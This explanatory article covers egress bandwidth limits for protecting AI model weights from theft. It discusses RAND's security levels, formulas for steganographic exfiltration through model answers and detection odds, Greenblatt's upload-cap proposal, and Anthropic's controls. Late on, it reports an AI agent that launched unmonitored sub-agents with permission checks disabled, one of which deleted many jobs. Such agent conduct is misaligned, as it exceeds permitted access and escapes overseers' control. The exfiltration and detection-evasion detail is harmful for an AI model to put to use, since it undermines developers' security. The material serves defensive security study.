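# Egress bandwidth controls for protecting AI model weights from theft

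## What egress bandwidth controls are, and their precedents in information security

An egress bandwidth control is a limit on how much data can leave the computers that hold an AI model's weights. "Egress" means outbound network traffic. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The weights of the most capable models take up terabytes, so a low enough limit makes them slow to steal, even for a thief who has broken into a machine that holds them. The AI company Anthropic adopted the measure in May 2025. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains a draft version that relies on a physical limit.

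### Weights and how a thief would take them

RAND, a US research organisation, described the problem in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which draws on interviews with about thirty specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. Training a leading model takes data, research and a great deal of computing. The report cites cost estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The weights hold the result of that spending. A thief who has them needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its layers fit together), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. Running the model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and restrictions, and the developer cannot take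 the copy back.

One reason to focus on weights rather than the architecture is their size, since an engineer can memorize an architecture but not terabytes of numbers.

A theft over a network happens in stages. The thief first gets a foothold, perhaps by tricking an employee out of a password or exploiting a flaw in outdated software, then collects more credentials and privileges until some account or machine within reach can read the weights. The thief then copies the weights out, which security specialists call exfiltration. RAND lists 38 methods that help an attacker along this path, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-in, and warns that a strong defence against one category of attack does not protect against the others. An egress limit acts only on the copying, so it does not keep the thief out, but it works even if nobody knows which method the thief used, as long as the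 weights leave by the network.

### What counts as an egress bandwidth control

An egress bandwidth control is any limit on outbound data from the systems that hold the weights, whether the limit raises an alarm, blocks the traffic or is a physical property of the equipment. A full specification includes where traffic is counted (such as at a single server or at the edge of a data centre), which traffic counts, over what period, and what happens when the count reaches the limit. Leaving one of these out can make the limit nearly meaningless. For example, a cap on each connection does little if a thief can open a thousand connections.

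Egress limits are easy to confuse with some other measures that protect weights. Access control determines who may read the weights, whereas an egress limit applies to everyone, including authorized employees and thieves who have logged in as them. Encryption makes a copied file useless without the key, but an ordinary server must hold the weights in decrypted form while the model runs, and a thief who controls the server can copy them then. Content inspection, which vendors sell as data loss prevention, examines outgoing traffic for material that should stay inside. Thieves can evade it by encrypting or disguising what they send, but counting bytes works regardless of their content.

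An air gap is the absence of any network connection to the outside, so it limits outbound network traffic to zero. It suits internal research better than a commercial service whose customers expect answers over the internet. People still carry data across an air gap on discs and drives, and an organisation can also limit how much they carry.

AI companies also limit how many requests a customer may send. RAND recommends such a limit for each set of login credentials, reasoning that even at 100 tokens per second, extracting the weights through the model's answers would probably take months. But someone who copies the weights file directly from the server sends no requests, so only a count of outgoing data would detect the theft.

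The mildest form of egress control is an alarm. Software compares the outgoing volume with what is normal for that system and alerts a person when it exceeds a threshold. This doesn't interrupt legitimate work, but it also doesn't stop a theft unless someone sees the alert, believes it and acts. A thief can avoid setting off the alarm by sending data slowly enough to stay under the threshold.

A rate cap limits how much data can leave per second or per day, and holds back or drops the rest. It works without anyone monitoring it. On its own, though, it only delays theft, since a thief who can keep going long enough can extract all the weights at any rate above zero. A total cap, also called an upload limit, fixes how much data may leave over the model's useful life. If that amount is well below the size of the weights, a thief cannot get a full copy through that boundary, however long they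 try. But the developer has to predict how much data the model will ever need to send, because responses to customers count toward the cap just as stolen weights would.

Either kind of cap can be enforced in software or in hardware. The difference matters most against skilled attackers, because a thief who has taken over a machine can often rewrite its settings, but the maximum bit rate of a cable is a physical limit that no setting can change.

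### Limits on outbound data at SL1 to SL5

The SL1 to SL5 scale also comes from RAND. Each security level describes the attackers a system should be able to hold off and lists the measures that the interviewed experts thought necessary. Limits on outbound data first appear at SL3.

| Level | Attackers | Measures on outbound volume |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate-effort attempts | None |
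| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Alarm on marked rises in traffic; a cap on one type of staff access, for example under 1% of the weights' size a year |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | A hardware cap on all network connections together, for example 5% of the weights' size a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | In addition, at most 50GB a month out of a completely isolated network, by any route |

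The SL3 cap is part of one of several arrangements for letting staff work with the weights. Researchers may run any code on the server, as long as their combined output stays very small. In the worked example, one channel takes code and data in and another sends results out at no more than 400KB an hour. Each researcher might have a monthly quota of 1GB, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. RAND converts 400KB an hour to "about 100 bits per second", but the correct figure is about 890, so RAND seems to have confused bits with bytes. The quotas also need to be set carefully, because 50 researchers using theirs in full would take out 50GB a month. For a one-terabyte model, that is 5 percent of the weights' size every month, far more than 1 percent a year.

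SL4 closes the gaps between separate allowances by applying one limit to the combined traffic over all continuous connections between the protected machines and the outside world. The suggested limit of 5 percent a year is higher than the SL3 figure, but it has to cover all of that traffic, including what customers receive. RAND offers the 5 percent figure as an example and says that setting the threshold accurately needs more research.

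SL5 keeps every SL4 measure and adds a ceiling of 50GB a month, which alone would allow 60 percent of a one-terabyte model to leave in a year. The ceiling includes drives and paper documents, each of which several people must review and approve before it leaves. Weights may also leave inside special tamperproof devices, which don't count toward the ceiling. The report's assessment in 2024 was that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

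RAND describes a "heated debate" among experts about limits on output. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and impossible to apply without severely harming that work. The report recommends the limits without resolving the dispute. The experts may have disagreed partly because they were picturing different machines. A server on which a few dozen researchers run experiments has little reason to send out much data, while one that answers the public has to send a great deal.

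### Earlier uses of the idea

Monitoring the volume of outgoing traffic is ordinary practice in information security. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a catalogue of safeguards for government and other systems. Its entry SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", calls for organisations to prevent the exfiltration of information and to run exfiltration tests at intervals they choose. The discussion under the entry lists techniques, including traffic profile analysis, which looks for departures from the expected volume and types of traffic. Other listed techniques include disconnecting external network interfaces except when they are needed and monitoring for "beaconing", the signals that planted software sends to its controller.

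In this entry, NIST treats volume only as a reason for suspicion. It sets no threshold in bytes and does not ask for a cap, so an organisation could follow the entry without limiting bandwidth. Thiergart and colleagues build on this catalogue and add the physical limit.

Numbers appear in a much older document. In 1985 the US Department of Defense (1985) issued its criteria for judging computers that handle classified information, which became known as the Orange Book. One section deals with covert channels, meaning any route by which a program can pass on information in breach of the system's security policy. A program might write to a storage location that another program can read, or it might vary its use of a shared resource so that a second program can read a message in the changing response times. Designers could not remove all such channels, and slowing them down often slowed the computer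 for its legitimate users too. So the guideline grades them by speed:

- Above 100 bits per second, a channel counts as high-bandwidth. The reason was practical: many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak as fast as a common device normally printed or displayed its output.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings.
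- Where a channel may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, the system should be able to audit its use wherever possible, so that administrators can detect a serious leak.

A rate cap on weights involves the same trade-off, tolerating some leakage to keep the machine usable. The Department of Defense was concerned with much smaller secrets, however. A 256-bit encryption key gets through a channel of one bit per second in under five minutes. The 400KB an hour that RAND suggests for researchers is almost nine times the rate that counted as high in 1985, and it can be a sensible limit only because model weights are so much bigger than a key or a memo.

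Cryptographers have asked whether a small secret could be deliberately made large to make it harder to steal. In 2006, Dziembowski, and independently Di Crescenzo, Lipton and Walfish, introduced what is now called the bounded retrieval model. It assumes that malicious software on a machine can read everything there but can send out only a limited amount of data before someone removes it. At a conference in 2013, Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, said he expected such software to have "a very, very narrow pipeline to the outside world". He said he would like Coca-Cola's secret to be stored in a terabyte file instead of a kilobyte one.

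In *Big-Key Symmetric Encryption*, Bellare, Kane and Rogaway (2016) turned the idea into a practical scheme. Sender and receiver share a huge random key, for instance a terabyte long. For each message, the sender picks a fresh random number, which determines a few hundred positions in the big key. A scrambling function turns the bits at those positions into an ordinary short key, which encrypts the message. The sender includes the random number with the message so that the receiver can look up the same positions. Both read only a tiny part of the big key each time, so the added burden is almost entirely storage. A thief cannot know in advance which positions a message will use.

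The protection this gives depends on λ, the fraction of the key stolen, and p, the number of positions. The thief's chance of guessing all p bits is about 2^(−p·w), where w = −log₂(1 − H⁻¹(1 − λ)), H is the binary entropy function (a standard measure of uncertainty), and H⁻¹ is the smaller of its two inverses. With a tenth of the key stolen and 500 positions, the chance is about 2^(−274), which is effectively zero. With half the key stolen, w falls from about 0.55 to 0.17 and the chance rises to about 2^(−84).

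A thief who copied a tenth of the key's bits and guessed the rest would get each requested bit right 55 percent of the time. Bellare and colleagues show that a thief can do better by using an error-correcting code to send a compact, imprecise description of the whole key. The best success rate per bit is about 68 percent under their formula. A thief who can choose what to send therefore gets more out of a small allowance than one would expect from the byte count. Bellare and Dai (2017) later made such schemes faster by reading the key in blocks, since the number of reads from slow storage was the main source of delay.

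These schemes assume a limit on how much data the thief can extract, and an egress control is one way to enforce it. Dziembowski's version, in which the malicious code can send data only until it is removed, corresponds to a rate cap combined with detection, and a fixed limit on the amount stolen corresponds to a cap on total egress.

Model weights are already large, so they do not need the terabyte of padding that cryptographers add to a key to make it harder to steal. But the cryptographers' mathematics does not apply to weights, because it relies on a random key and a scheme designed to make a partial copy worthless. A model may still perform well after its weights are rounded to fewer digits, and part of a model may be dangerous by itself, so RAND advises setting limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size. Weights are also harder to isolate because they are in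 constant use. An inference server, which runs the model to answer requests, needs enough outbound bandwidth to send those answers to people outside, and a thief who controls the server can try to send pieces of the weights over the same connection.

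## How a limit on outbound data uses the size of the weights

The time it takes to copy a file over a network is the file's size divided by the transfer rate. One terabyte is 8×10^12 bits, so a thief using all of a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes. A slower connection makes the theft proportionally longer. The first three rates in this table are illustrations, and the last is RAND's SL4 example of 5 percent of the weights' size per year, converted to a steady rate.

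| Outbound rate | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |
| About 13 kbit/s | 20 years |

These times hold only if the cap applies to the total traffic leaving the protected machines. Suppose a company runs its model on 10,000 servers and caps each at 1 Mbit/s. A thief who controls them all can have each one send a different piece of the weights, for a total of 10 Gbit/s, and the theft takes 13 minutes again instead of 93 days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends restricting and monitoring all outbound channels. It also suggests letting a message leave an inference server only in response to an incoming request, so that a compromised server cannot start sending on its own.

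### The chance of finishing unnoticed

Delay is only useful if the defender finds the thief in the meantime. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, put delay and detection into one simple model. Their thief has already broken into an inference server and can read the weights, but cannot walk out with a drive. The defender inspects outgoing traffic and lets through only what looks like a normal answer. So the thief opens customer accounts and has the server hide pieces of the weights in the answers it sends to them. (Hiding data inside innocent-looking content is known as steganography.) The number of days this takes is

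T = M / (E × N × s)

and the chance of finishing unnoticed is (1 − p)^T, where:

- M is the size of the weights in bits.
- E is the number of bits the service sends to an average user per day.
- N is the number of accounts the thief uses each day.
- s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data.
- p is the chance that the defender detects the theft on any given day.

The published formula also multiplies M by a compression factor, since a thief can compress the weights before sending them. The figures here are for uncompressed weights.

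Brown and colleagues chose values to fit a model like GPT-4. They assume 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits each, which gives M = 2.88×10^13 bits, or 3.6 terabytes. They assume each user receives ten pages of text a day, which gives E = 240,000 bits. The thief can run up to 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 percent of an assumed 100 million daily users, because they think a larger share would be easy to spot. They set s at 0.1 because earlier research had hidden up to 5 bits in a word, and an average word takes up about 40 bits. They set p at 0.001 but say this value depends heavily on the situation.

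With these values the thief collects 4.8×10^9 bits a day, about as much as a dial-up modem could carry. T is 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, and the chance of going unnoticed for that long is 0.25 percent.

The result depends heavily on what the service sends. The paper also considers users who receive images, speech and video, and its inputs give these results for uncompressed weights:

| What an average user receives per day | Bits per user per day | Time to steal the weights | Chance of going unnoticed |
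|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 240,000 | 6,000 days | 0.25% |
| The same, plus one image | 12 million | 118 days | 89% |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 243 million | 6 days | 99% |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 9.2 billion | Under 4 hours | Over 99.9% |

Raising the outbound limit to allow one image a day is enough to make a theft likely to succeed when it would otherwise be hopeless. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from those that assemble images and sound for users, and connecting the two with a low-bandwidth link. A thief would then have to get the weights out through a link with only enough bandwidth for text.

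The weakest part of the model is its assumption that p, the daily chance of detection, stays the same however much the thief sends. The paper lists this among its limitations. With p fixed, a thief should always send as fast as possible, because a shorter theft means fewer days at risk. But a volume alarm is meant to make fast theft riskier. If p rose in proportion to the amount sent per day, sending faster would gain the thief almost nothing, because the higher daily risk would offset the shorter theft. In the case with one image a day, raising p from 0.1 to 1 percent cuts the chance of escape from 89 to 31 percent.

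*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) provides some evidence on how detection varies with speed. It tests a detector that checks whether a server's answers are ones the model would really have produced. The defender can consult it after every response while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen level. Across four models, the detector quickly caught every data stream from attackers who ignored the random seed used in choosing each token. Some attackers who took the seed into account escaped detection for 250 responses, but they sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token. That rate is on the order of a hundredth of what Brown and colleagues allow their thief, and it would stretch the 16-year theft to more than a thousand years.

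### A total cap smaller than the model

In February 2024, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research published Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, which proposed capping total outbound data at less than the size of the weights. Greenblatt wanted the cap to hold even if a thief controlled every inference server.

Enforcing such a cap mostly means counting bits, which is simpler than most security work. Greenblatt suggests splitting the signal in the outgoing fibre-optic cables and feeding it to several independent counters, each built on different hardware so that one hidden flaw cannot disable them all.

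Answers to customers could quickly use up the allowance. Under Brown and colleagues' assumptions, 100 million users receive a total of 3 terabytes of text a day, so a cap equal to the size of the weights, 3.6 terabytes, would run out in 29 hours. The proposal therefore requires the model to send fewer tokens or use fewer bits for each one.

Greenblatt argues that how companies spend money limits the number of tokens a model generates. If a company expected its best model to process vastly more text in use than in training, it would usually do better to spend more on training and get a better model. He therefore expects lifetime use to be at most 10 to 100 times the training data, and perhaps less than the training data. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which are findings on how to get the most capable model from a given amount of computing, a developer trains on about 20 tokens per parameter.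 He concludes that the number of tokens generated might be roughly similar to the number of parameters. This estimate is loose, since lifetime use of 100 times the training data would be 2,000 tokens per parameter.

Several things reduce the amount of data that has to leave the data centre. Most of the tokens a model processes are prompts, which travel inward. If a model generates several drafts, only the one selected has to be sent out, and its intermediate reasoning can usually stay inside. Researchers who run very large jobs could work in an adjoining data centre with its own upload limit. The argument is weakest for cheap models built for mass use, which may generate far more tokens than they have parameters.

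The condition for the cap to work is r × b < q. Here r is the number of tokens sent out per parameter over the model's life, b is the number of bits each token takes up in transmission, and q is the number of bits that store each parameter, such as 8 or 16. Greenblatt's main technical idea is a way to make b very small, using a weaker model that the developer can afford to lose:

1. An outer data centre receives the customer's prompt and passes it to an inner one, along with an ID number and a random seed.
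2. The strong model, whose weights exist only in the inner data centre, writes the answer.
3. The inner data centre encodes the answer using the weak model's predictions and sends out only the code.
4. The outer data centre has its own copy of the weak model, which it uses to turn the code back into text for the customer.

The encoding method, arithmetic coding, uses about −log₂(P) bits for a token to which the weak model gave probability P. A token with a probability of 99 percent takes about 0.014 bits, while one with a probability of 0.1 percent takes about 10. The answer therefore takes few bits to send wherever the weak model would have written the same thing. Greenblatt also suggests training the strong model to write short answers in wording that the weak model can predict, as long as quality does not suffer much.

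To let customers see answers as the model writes them, he imagines each message carrying ten tokens for each of 128 customers. At 0.1 bits per token, the content takes up about 130 bits, while standard internet packet headers take up at least 320. He therefore assumes a purpose-built protocol.

To show that the totals could work, he made a rough calculation for GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. He assumed that GPT-4's weights take up one terabyte and that each generation is ten times larger than the last, which puts GPT-6 at 10^14 bytes. He supposed that GPT-6 writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth. That is 8×10^14 tokens for 8 billion people. At 0.1 bits per token, the books come to 8×10^13 bits, or 10^13 bytes, which is a tenth of the size of the weights.

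At 1 bit per token, the books take up 10^14 bytes, as much as the weights, which leaves no margin. A second, more favourable estimate in the same post starts from a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. From this, the post estimates that GPT-6 would generate 2×10^14 tokens over six months, which would fill a quarter of the allowance at 1 bit per token.

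### How far outputs can be compressed

Fabien Roger, a colleague of Greenblatt's, ran a small experiment to see how close existing models came to the hoped-for 0.1 bits per token. He trained a larger model to answer instructions, trained a smaller one to imitate its answers, and measured how well the smaller one predicted new answers. Encoding the new answers using those predictions would take less than 1 bit per token, and this number fell as both models grew. But 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures, such as training the larger model to be predictable. The test was also fairly easy, because the larger model always chose its most probable next token, which made its answers more predictable than randomly sampled text.

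Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested compression on real conversations between people and chatbots. They used Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the shared predictor. On its own, it compressed the text to 0.18 of the size it would have under a code that treats every token as equally likely. They then sorted the conversations into ten topics and trained a small add-on to the model for each. The ratio fell to 0.09 with the right add-on, and to 0.10 when software chose the add-on from the prompt alone. A ratio of 0.09 is roughly 1.5 bits per token, about 15 times what Greenblatt hoped for.

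These methods reproduce the answer word for word, which a customer may not need. When Rinberg and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to rewrite its solutions to competition maths problems as briefly as possible, the ratio fell from 0.073 to 0.039. The rewrites were about a quarter of the original length but still needed about half the bits, because much of what the model cut was stock phrasing that had taken few bits to send.

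The most radical method avoids sending the full answer. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, drafts a solution and writes ten yes/no questions about it. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its draft. The questions don't need to cross the boundary, because the inner data centre can run an identical copy of Haiku to generate them. Only Opus's ten yes/no answers leave, at one bit each, so handling a billion requests a day this way would send out 1.25GB.

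The headline results are that ten answers recovered 23 to 72 percent of the gap between the models on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. These are percentages of the problems that Haiku had got wrong and a larger model had got right. The paper also includes a control in which Haiku answered its own questions, so that no information came from Opus:

| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answers itself | Opus answers |
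|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| GPQA (science, multiple choice) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |

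On the easier benchmarks, the first five rows, most of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. Opus added nine points in geometry and little or nothing elsewhere. On the harder sets, where Rinberg and colleagues see more value in Opus's answers, the difference is still under two points, and on AIME the control did better. Larger gains on the Python problems and Humanity's Last Exam appeared only when Opus also wrote the questions, which was meant to simulate a better small model. Opus could also see the correct solution when it answered, which it could not do with a real customer's question. So for now the ten-bit method is weak evidence that a strong model's abilities can pass through a very narrow channel.

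Word-for-word compression requires both data centres to calculate exactly the same probabilities, because small rounding differences between machines can turn the rest of a message into nonsense. Rinberg and colleagues limit the damage by restarting the code at intervals, but they consider the general problem unsolved.

### Output volumes and model sizes in 2026

The 8×10^14 tokens in the GPT-6 example, about a book for every person on Earth, no longer seem an enormous amount of text. In May 2026 Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, up from 480 trillion a year earlier, according to Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026). At that rate, Google processes 8×10^14 tokens in just over a week. By October, the developer APIs for Google's own models were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, according to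 Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). That is about 1.4 quadrillion a month.

The proposal concerns the text that a single model sends out, so neither total is a fair test of it. Both totals combine many models, and such counts generally include prompts. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that an earlier total of this kind mostly reflected computing effort rather than real usage.

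*Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a count for one model. Neon processed 100 trillion tokens between its launch on November 18 and December 4, apparently counting prompts and answers together and leaving out Google's own apps. At that pace, it would process about 1.1×10^15 tokens in six months. If one token in ten were output, it would send out 1.1×10^14 tokens, about half the number that Greenblatt derived from Altman's statement. His estimate of the volume of text therefore holds up fairly well, though the one-in-ten share is only an assumption.

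His estimate of model size looks more doubtful. At 1 bit per token, 1.1×10^14 tokens take up 14 terabytes, and at 0.1 bits per token they take up 1.4 terabytes. Both are well under a cap based on a 100-terabyte model. But a model with a trillion parameters takes up only one or two terabytes. If the cap were that size, the outputs would far exceed it at 1 bit per token, and would come close to or exceed it even at 0.1 bits.

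Greenblatt later wrote that the strategy looked somewhat less compelling because companies, particularly OpenAI, had moved toward smaller models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so a small model that is cheap to run becomes more valuable. From the speed of OpenAI's o1-mini, he guessed with very low confidence that it had about 100 billion parameters. He thought the trend hurt his proposal less than it first appeared to, because customers do not usually need to receive the reasoning.

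A cap can still help when it has to be larger than the weights. If customers need a cap of ten times the weights' size, a thief must capture a tenth of everything the service sends to get a full copy out before the cap is reached. The accounts in Brown and colleagues' scenario receive 0.2 percent of what the service sends, so the thief would get only 2 percent of the weights even if every bit sent to those accounts were stolen data. The thief could also hide data in answers to real customers, but Greenblatt expects that customers would notice if the answers became strange or worse.

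In the original post, he estimated about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply make breaching the data centre's physical security the only way to steal the weights. He gave about 60 percent to the weaker claim that compressing outputs and restricting uploads is a useful layer of defence even without a firm guarantee. He said that he was not a security expert and that no specialist had reviewed the post.

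## Anthropic's controls, the SL5 draft standard and outside assessments

In May 2025, fifteen months after Greenblatt published his proposal, Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit outbound data from the systems that hold its weights. It was releasing Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, called for stronger protection for a model with that ability. This level of protection, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), combines filters that block dangerous requests with measures against theft of the weights.

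### The controls of May 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes four of more than 100 new security controls in some detail, starting with egress bandwidth controls. The others are a second person's approval for access to weights, a list of permitted software for company devices, and stricter review of code changes. Anthropic wrote that many of its controls followed the practice of other security-conscious organisations, but it called the egress limits "a more unique, experimental control" and its own version "preliminary". In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic said this control was more specific to protecting model weights. These remarks suggest that such limits were rare among AI developers at the time, though Anthropic named no competitors for comparison.

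Anthropic gave three reasons for limiting egress bandwidth. To restrict outbound data, the company first had to work out what was leaving its internal systems and by which routes, and this had already made it better at detecting and responding to attacks. The main reason was that Anthropic expected its rate limits to become low enough "over time" that even an attacker who had compromised much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. Unusual bandwidth use would reveal the attempt, and security systems could then block the traffic. Finally, Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and saw egress limits as a step towards that.

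This is a rate cap combined with an alarm, so its strength depends on the rate and on how quickly people act on the alarm. Anthropic published neither the rate nor the response time, and it did not say which systems the limits covered or give any test results. Its description is consistent with a limit that lets a thief finish in a few hours or one that stretches the theft over months.

A thief who knows the threshold can stay just below it, which is a good reason to keep it secret. That reason applies less to test results, such as the share of a dummy file that a simulated thief sent before the security team responded.

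Coverage is uncertain mainly because Claude also runs in other companies' data centres. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent security controls and gives nine examples, including audit logging, penetration testing and separation of systems. Egress limits are not among the examples, but the full requirements may include them.

The ASL-3 Security Standard aims to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy specifies which attackers count:

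| Type of attacker | Covered | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Outside groups | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on unknown software flaws |
| States | Broad campaigns that do not single out Anthropic | Programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Insiders | People with no access to systems that process weights | People who have such access or can request it, and anyone a state has recruited or coerced |

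Anthropic excluded states and state-level groups on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. The exclusions also remove much of the case for an egress limit. Such a limit is particularly valuable because it still works when a thief has got past every other control, and the excluded attackers are the most likely to get that far.

### What Anthropic has published since

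Anthropic still limits egress bandwidth, but its policy does not commit it to keep doing so. Earlier versions of the policy listed required controls, and the company came to see these lists as "overly rigid". In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls", but the specifics can change. Anthropic could therefore replace the egress limits with something it judged equally strong. A later version of the policy, 3.4, took effect in July 2026.

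Version 3.0 also contains recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security roughly equal to SL4 once AI systems can help moderately resourced groups, such as teams backed by experts, make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, or can automate the work of large research teams. RAND calls for a hardware cap at SL4. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own, because it thinks the world could be less safe if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead.

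The policy requires regular Risk Reports. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, lists egress limits first among ten notable controls. It describes them as network-level restrictions on transfer rates out of sensitive environments, which make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". The description no longer includes the word "preliminary" or the forecast that theft before detection would become very difficult. "More time-consuming" is a much weaker claim, since any limit that slows a thief at all would satisfy it. The entry does make clear that the control caps the transfer rate, but it does not mention a cap on the total amount transferred.

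Egress limits again come first among the ten controls in the August edition, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic has redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the egress limits have known gaps.

ai.rud.is also reports three trends that Anthropic expects to make weights harder to protect. The company keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies in quality. Models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. And as Anthropic closes other ways of getting at a model's abilities, for example by checking customers' identities more strictly and making distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. The added capacity is a particular problem for egress limits, because each new site that holds a copy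 of the weights is another place from which they can leave. One site without a limit would be enough for a thief who could reach it.

Anthropic has changed its plans for air-gapped networks more than once. It tracks them in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that includes experimental "moonshot" security projects. In May 2026 it wrote that, after initial discussions, it doubted such networks would be practical within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It also postponed the deadline for the first phase of this work from mid-May to the end of September, to free people for more ordinary security improvements.

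An update on October 19 was more optimistic. Anthropic had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to find out how much extreme security would reduce productivity. It had looked at which systems would take longest to convert to air-gapped operation, but had given little attention to comparable physical security. It had listed the necessary controls and begun putting them into production, and it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

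None of the roadmap's updates mentions egress limits, but they would probably still be needed with this kind of isolation. An inference system that serves customers has to send answers out, and a limit on that remaining connection would be one of the main things stopping a thief inside the system from taking a full copy of the weights.

A rate cap also depends on someone noticing the theft, and a company can miss activity on its own sensitive machines. According to ai.rud.is's account of an incident in the August report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and these were not monitored either. Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, and a thief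 copying weights would try not to delete anything. The gap was in the monitoring of AI agents, and network alarms are a separate system that may work better.

### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of the draft SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, in March 2026. The standard would confine all work that needs direct access to the weights to isolated parts of the network called Weight Enclaves, with hardware that caps the amount of data leaving them. The cap is meant to work even if every detector fails, whereas Anthropic's control slows a theft to give detectors time to catch it.

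The design depends on the stated assumption that the model is much larger than the outputs anyone needs from it. This is reasonable for an enclave where a small team studies a very large model and mostly needs results and summaries. It is doubtful for a popular commercial model of moderate size, because the estimate for Gemini 4 Neon suggests that such a model's outputs can exceed its weights in size even after compression.

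If several enclaves hold the same model, their combined allowance also needs to be small enough to be safe, so each enclave gets less as the service grows.

The cap mainly hinders work that moves large files. Under the draft, transfers too big for the cap travel on encrypted physical media. A courier who delivers a one-terabyte drive in a day moves data at an average of 93 Mbit/s. Someone who steals an encrypted drive on the way cannot read it without the key. Security then depends as much on the people who load the drives and manage the keys as on the network cap.

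The cap may rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites would need to exchange data constantly and couriers can't help with that. Usually, each site trains on different data, and the sites then combine the results by exchanging updates about as large as the weights. For a one-terabyte model, a single exchange would take nine days at 10 Mbit/s, and a training run may need many thousands of exchanges. Developers can exchange less data or do so less often, but they would need an enormous reduction to fit under a cap tight enough to protect the weights. A company that already trains across several data centres would have to choose between adopting the cap and continuing to train that way.

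The draft's acknowledgements include Anthropic staff, which shows some contact between the company and the project but does not commit Anthropic to adopting the standard. For now the standard describes a goal. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic stated in its August report that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet protect its weights from sophisticated insiders and from states with new attack methods.

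### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

The most detailed public challenge to Anthropic's weight security concerns the companies that house its servers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably failing to meet its own ASL-3 Security Standard, under which it had promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centres, and two of them also develop leading models or depend heavily on a company that does. Habryka reasoned that if a senior executive at one of them approved a theft, the company's own team could get almost unlimited physical access to machines that hold the weights, and he doubted that Anthropic could withstand such an attack.

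Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the providers could extract the weights even with support from their top executives. Habryka reported that Clinton later said a May 14, 2025 policy change addressed the concern. That change had removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard covers.

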